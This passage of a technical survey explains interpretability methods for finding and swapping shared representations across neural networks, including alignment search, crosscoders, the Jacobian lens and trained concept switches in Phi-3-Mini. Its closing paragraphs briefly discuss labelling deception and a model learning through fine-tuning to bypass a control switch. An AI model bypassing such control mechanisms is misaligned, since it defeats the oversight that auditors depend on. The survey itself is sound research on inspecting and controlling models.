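where h is the activation for the base input and g the one for the source input. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

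Suppose a network should answer "yes" only if two switches, p and q, are both on (1 instead of 0). Its activation has three numbers:

h = p·(0.6, 0.8, 0) + q·(−0.8, 0.6, 0) + r·(0, 0, 1)

where r is something irrelevant, such as the length of the input. The later layers compute −0.2·h₁ + 1.4·h₂, which equals p + q, and answer "yes" if the result is above 1.5. The base input has p = 0, q = 1 and r = 5, and the source has p = 1, q = 0 and r = 2. Copying p from the source turns both switches on, so the predicted answer is "yes".

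| Part swapped | Edited activation | p + q as the network computes it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.8, 0.6, 5) | 1.00 | No |
| First number | (0.6, 0.6, 5) | 0.72 | No |
| Second number | (−0.8, 0.8, 5) | 1.28 | No |
| All three numbers | (0.6, 0.8, 2) | 1.00 | No |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.2, 1.4, 5) | 2.00 | Yes |

No single number holds p, and swapping everything brings q along with it. Only the swap along the right direction changes p alone.

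Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't. The natural algorithm has one variable for each pair, "equal" or "unequal". Distributed alignment search (DAS) found subspaces for the two variables with 100% accuracy, while alignments limited to groups of individual neurons reached at most 73%, where chance is about 50%. The 100% is the best of three runs and was measured on the data used for the search.

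High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a subspace represents the variable it is named for. In a second task, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words, again with 100% accuracy. But Geiger and colleagues could split this subspace almost perfectly into representations of the two words' identities. The same check on the first network gave 51% accuracy, so its subspace does seem to represent the relation itself.

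Plain DAS also requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that learns the number during the search.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended the method to two networks. Each gets its own rotation, with a single scale, and the search adjusts both rotations until the first k rotated coordinates are interchangeable. To move the shared part from network A to network B, one computes

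h_B′ = Q_B⁻¹·[(I − D)·Q_B·h_B + D·Q_A·h_A]

where Q_A and Q_B are the two rotations and D keeps the first k coordinates. The search trains on swaps from A to B, from B to A, and within each network. The swaps within a network push information that doesn't affect behaviour out of the shared coordinates. Grant reports the accuracy of whichever direction works worst, so a map that works only one way can't score well.

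Like Kim and Han's anchors, Grant's method gives each model its own map into common coordinates, so twelve models would need only twelve rotations. But Grant has so far tested only two models at a time, and adding more might make each fit worse.

Most of the experiments use small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running state of 128 numbers. In the main task, the network sees 1 to 20 objects and must then produce the same number of response tokens. Two networks trained from different random weights could exchange states successfully, and as few as four shared dimensions were enough to transfer the behaviour.

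Grant compared subspace swaps with model stitching, which replaces the receiving network's whole state with a mapped one. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, but it is an easier test because the map can use information that the source network ignores and has to produce only one state that gives each answer. A subspace swap has to work with the rest of the receiving network's state. The same caution applies to the earlier experiments that replaced whole activations.

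The search also failed in some cases, which suggests that two networks can both represent numbers without sharing a way to control them. Recurrent networks and small transformers had similar states by two standard measures, including CKA, but swaps between them worked badly. The transformers recalculate the count at every step, so changing one state doesn't change what they do next. Networks trained to count, to round the count to a multiple of three, or to give its remainder after division by four each had a subspace for the number, but those subspaces were not fully interchangeable. In another comparison, the count from the main task matched the number of remaining operations in an arithmetic network better than it matched that network's running total.

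In the one experiment with larger language models, Grant fine-tuned three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on toxic text and three on nontoxic text. Swaps between toxic copies were more accurate than swaps between toxic and nontoxic ones. The nontoxic copies showed no significant difference. Accuracy here means predicting the tokens that the source model generated, most of which need not be toxic, so the result could partly reflect differences in style. The copies also inherited their coordinates from the same model. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can be used to distinguish copies than that it identifies a control for toxicity.

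Grant also tried a case in which one network's states can be recorded but not edited, as with most recordings from brains. Adding recorded states as targets made swaps into that network more accurate than either kind of stitching. Checking the accuracy still required editing the network, which would be difficult with a real brain.

### Swaps through an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the predicted output without touching the part of the network that normally does the job. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output:

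- activation: h = (x, 0, x)
- output: 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third number carries the signal from x to the output. The first also varies with x but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it were not always zero, so it is a dormant pathway.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length 1, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, as a researcher looking for x would hope, even though the third coordinate, which normally carries x, is still 1. The swap works because the first coordinate differs between the inputs, and swapping along this direction uses that difference to change the second coordinate, which affects the output.

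They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. It fills in the name that has appeared only once, "Mary", and part of the mechanism records which of the two names came first. Replacing this record with one from a prompt with the opposite order should make the model prefer "John". They used DAS to find a direction for this record in the MLP of layer 8, which plays little part in the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part not read by three attention heads known to copy the name.

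| Part swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. The problem did not show up when the test data used new names, objects and sentence templates, so testing on new inputs is not enough to rule out a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues even found such a direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

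*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, and that a subspace that includes some of this variation is simply a fact about the network. It also argues that the removal test rejects good directions. In the copying network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), but the part of it that the output uses is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

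That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at a length of 0.45. If it is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires, the output is 5 again. The suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 when treated this way, because the output depends on only one direction and the used part of any vector lies along it. The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in the toy network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the next step uses 768 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions.

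The reply is more convincing about the size of the effect. A direction that changes the answer 4.2% of the time, in a model that gets over 90% of these questions right, looks like a failed search. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of a network often contribute to the same behaviour, so one part that halves the preference matters. This may be right for explaining a model, but a direction that works so rarely is too unreliable for controlling one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise a similar experiment on factual recall, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

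Both groups' experiments favour editing the residual stream, where every earlier contribution at a token passes through the edited activation. For directions found elsewhere, researchers should remove the part of the direction that the model ignores, rescale the rest to length 1 and repeat the swap. They should also swap the whole activation at that location. An edit through a dormant pathway may still be useful for control, but its success in two models wouldn't show that the models share a representation, since even random weights can contain such a pathway.

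### Maps that can align anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS normally uses a rotation, but its definition allows any invertible map. They proved that if any such map can be used, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs give different activations and that the later layers can produce every output.

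Intuitively, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable itself and place that variable in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map selects an activation from which the network gives the predicted answer. The network then contributes little more than activations that distinguish one input from another.

The experiments support this. With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy on the two-pair equality task in networks with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100% in randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. In the Pythia language models, the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training went on. A map's simplicity is therefore evidence, but researchers have no agreed rule for how much complexity to accept in return for higher accuracy.

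The general proof doesn't apply when the search is limited to rotations, but some of the risk remains. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. It couldn't beat chance in small ones, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Large language models are big enough that a search could succeed by accident in the same way. The direct control is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same size, with the same type of map and number of dimensions, and measure the score.

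*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that even a strange map gives control in principle, and proposes testing whether the map explains anything by trying it on new inputs. Suppose a researcher uses prices in dollars to find a subspace for whether a price lies between two limits. If the network really uses that variable, swapping activations in the subspace should also work for prices in Turkish lira. There would be no reason to expect this of a map that had only memorised the dollar examples.

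*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that three other restrictions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it: giving each variable a separate part of the system, penalising maps that hide a causal influence, and changing several variables at once.

Methods that fit a map to behaviour run the greatest risk of finding a spurious alignment, because the search accepts any map that produces the right output. The risk is lower for Cheng and colleagues' rotations, which were fitted to pairs of activations rather than to answers, and rotations fitted to shuffled pairs almost never worked. Model Alignment Search does train on behaviour, but its failures to align recurrent networks with transformers show that its rotations can't align everything.

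### Dictionaries shared by several models

Subspace searches need a variable chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead produce a whole dictionary of features, and a crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for several models or layers. For two models reading the same text, it computes one list of feature strengths f and uses it to reconstruct both activations:

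f = ReLU(E_A·h_A + E_B·h_B + b)

predicted h_A = f₁·a₁ + f₂·a₂ + … + c_A

predicted h_B = f₁·b₁ + f₂·b₂ + … + c_B

Training reduces the reconstruction errors and keeps most of the strengths at zero. Feature 1 then has a vector a₁ in model A and a vector b₁ in model B, which are natural candidates for a matching pair of steering vectors. If b₁ is almost zero, the feature belongs only to A. Universal sparse autoencoders followed in 2025 and were first applied to vision models. They have a separate encoder for each model, and the strengths computed from any one model must reconstruct the activations of all of them.

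The evidence for both methods mainly shows that the same feature responds to the same inputs in different models. Training rewards only reconstruction, so a shared feature can describe both models' activations accurately even if one model doesn't use it. To show that a shared feature controls both models, researchers would have to add a₁ to A and b₁ to B, then compare the effects with those of native and random vectors.

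*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons not to take success for granted. It compared steering methods in two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each layer tested, and scored answers for the concept, relevance and fluency, as Yang and colleagues later did. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than a plain difference of means at steering and at detecting concepts. The only activation edit competitive with prompting and fine-tuning was the paper's own method, which trains one direction to detect and steer at the same time.

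The autoencoders did poorly partly because the experimenters chose features by their existing labels or by how well they detected the concept in training examples. A feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily produce it. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reported that discarding features with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold, making sparse autoencoders competitive with the supervised methods. Shared dictionaries need the same filter, applied separately in each model.

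### Directions labelled by the Jacobian lens

Features from a dictionary need labels, and two models' labels may not agree. Anthropic's 2026 paper on a "verbalizable workspace" in language models used a method that labels directions with output tokens. This is the Jacobian lens. At a given layer, one measures how a small change to the activation changes the final activation, and averages the answer over many texts. The result is a matrix J. If w is the output embedding of a token such as "Paris", then

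v = Jᵀ·w

is the direction at that layer which raises the score of "Paris" most for a change of a given size.

Suppose J doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged, and w = (1, 1). Then v = (2, 1), and adding 0.1·v raises the score of "Paris" by 0.5. A researcher can calculate the "Paris" direction in any model whose vocabulary includes that token, without examples of the behaviour or a map between models.

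But two vectors with the same label don't necessarily correspond to each other. Suppose model B is identical except that its first coordinate is already twice as large. B's J is the identity, so its "Paris" direction is (1, 1). The vector that corresponds to (2, 1) in B is (4, 1), which is 31° away from (1, 1). Both raise the score of "Paris", but they may have different side effects. The lens's directions transform as probes do when the coordinates change, so a map fitted to pairs of them would have the same weakness as Lee, Weber and colleagues' map from output embeddings.

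Elie's *J-space, open models* gives early data on how similar these directions are across open models, comparing dictionaries for 4,096 common tokens at matching depths. Different models had a CKA of about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas two separate fits of the same model had about 0.997. An AI agent ran most of the experiments and wrote the article, and Elie does not claim expertise, so the figures need independent checks. CKA also compares only geometry. Within one layer, the 4,096 directions occupied an effective 200 to 600 dimensions, so pushing along one token's direction will usually push related tokens as well.

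The labels also limit what the lens can describe. A tendency to give up on a line of reasoning, for example, may have no obvious token, unlike "Paris" or "dog".

### Sixteen switches in Phi-3-Mini

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, chose where to put the concepts instead of searching for them. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini. They assigned each of five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming) one to four neighbouring dimensions in every layer. A high value means the text calls for the concept, and a value near zero means it doesn't.

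They trained all of the model's weights on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text, in two stages. In the first, they wrote the correct values into the reserved dimensions so the model could learn to use them. In the second, they let the model produce the values and penalised it when these differed from the correct ones, gradually increasing the penalty. The labels depended on meaning, so a question about the world's most popular pet was labelled as being about dogs even if the word never appeared.

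After training, the model set the switches reliably from the fifth layer onwards. Ye and Cui then overwrote them while it answered "Tell me a funny story". The model wrote about a dog with animals and dogs on, about owls and squirrels with animals on and dogs off, and about a dog learning to code with programming, animals and dogs on. These are selected examples, and Ye and Cui report no success rate, random-switch control or comparison with ordinary steering vectors.

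To measure where the model stores its information, Ye and Cui trained linear probes to detect each concept at layer 10. The probes used all 3,072 dimensions of the original model but only the 3,056 unreserved dimensions of the trained one.

| Concept | Fall in accuracy, in points | Original model | After training, without the switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Dogs | 10.3 | 70.2% | 59.9% |
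| Animals | 9.8 | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 9.4 | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 4.3 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance, with no switch | 1.6 | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Information about the five switched concepts became harder to find elsewhere, while information about finance, which had no switch, barely changed. Ye and Cui conclude that the model saves space by discarding copies of what the switches already supply. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but a lot of information remains, especially about programming, and a single concept without a switch is a weak control. A copy of the model fine-tuned on the same texts without switches would be a better one.

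The first training stage also suggests a simpler reason for the model to rely on the switches. Each text had a randomly chosen set of concepts, and the inserted values identified them. At the start of a story, the model could use these values to predict content that the words had not yet revealed. Any model trained to predict the next token would learn to use this information, whether or not it was short of space.

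Reserving 16 dimensions reduced general ability only slightly. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 on a standard test. It was 12.04 with 64 reserved dimensions and 12.22 with 128. At roughly three dimensions per concept, a thousand concepts would take up the entire residual stream, so this design can't replace a large dictionary of features.

Building an interface into the models solves the problem of coordinates. If developers reserved the same dimensions for the same concepts in several models, researchers would know in advance where to look, and a setting could carry over without a map between models. The objection about flexible maps would also lose most of its force, since there would be no map to fit. But developers would have to retrain each model and label the training data for every concept. This is manageable for dogs and food, but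 deception is hard to label, and a switch trained on obvious lies might stay off during subtler ones.

Searching for a shared subspace works on existing models, including for behaviours that nobody planned for. It also leaves the model unchanged, which matters to anyone auditing it. Turning off a built-in switch may not remove the behaviour on inputs unlike the training texts, because other copies of the concept remain in the model. Later fine-tuning could also teach the model to bypass the switch. Ye and Cui installed their switches in only one model, so whether the same setting would have the same effect in another is untested.
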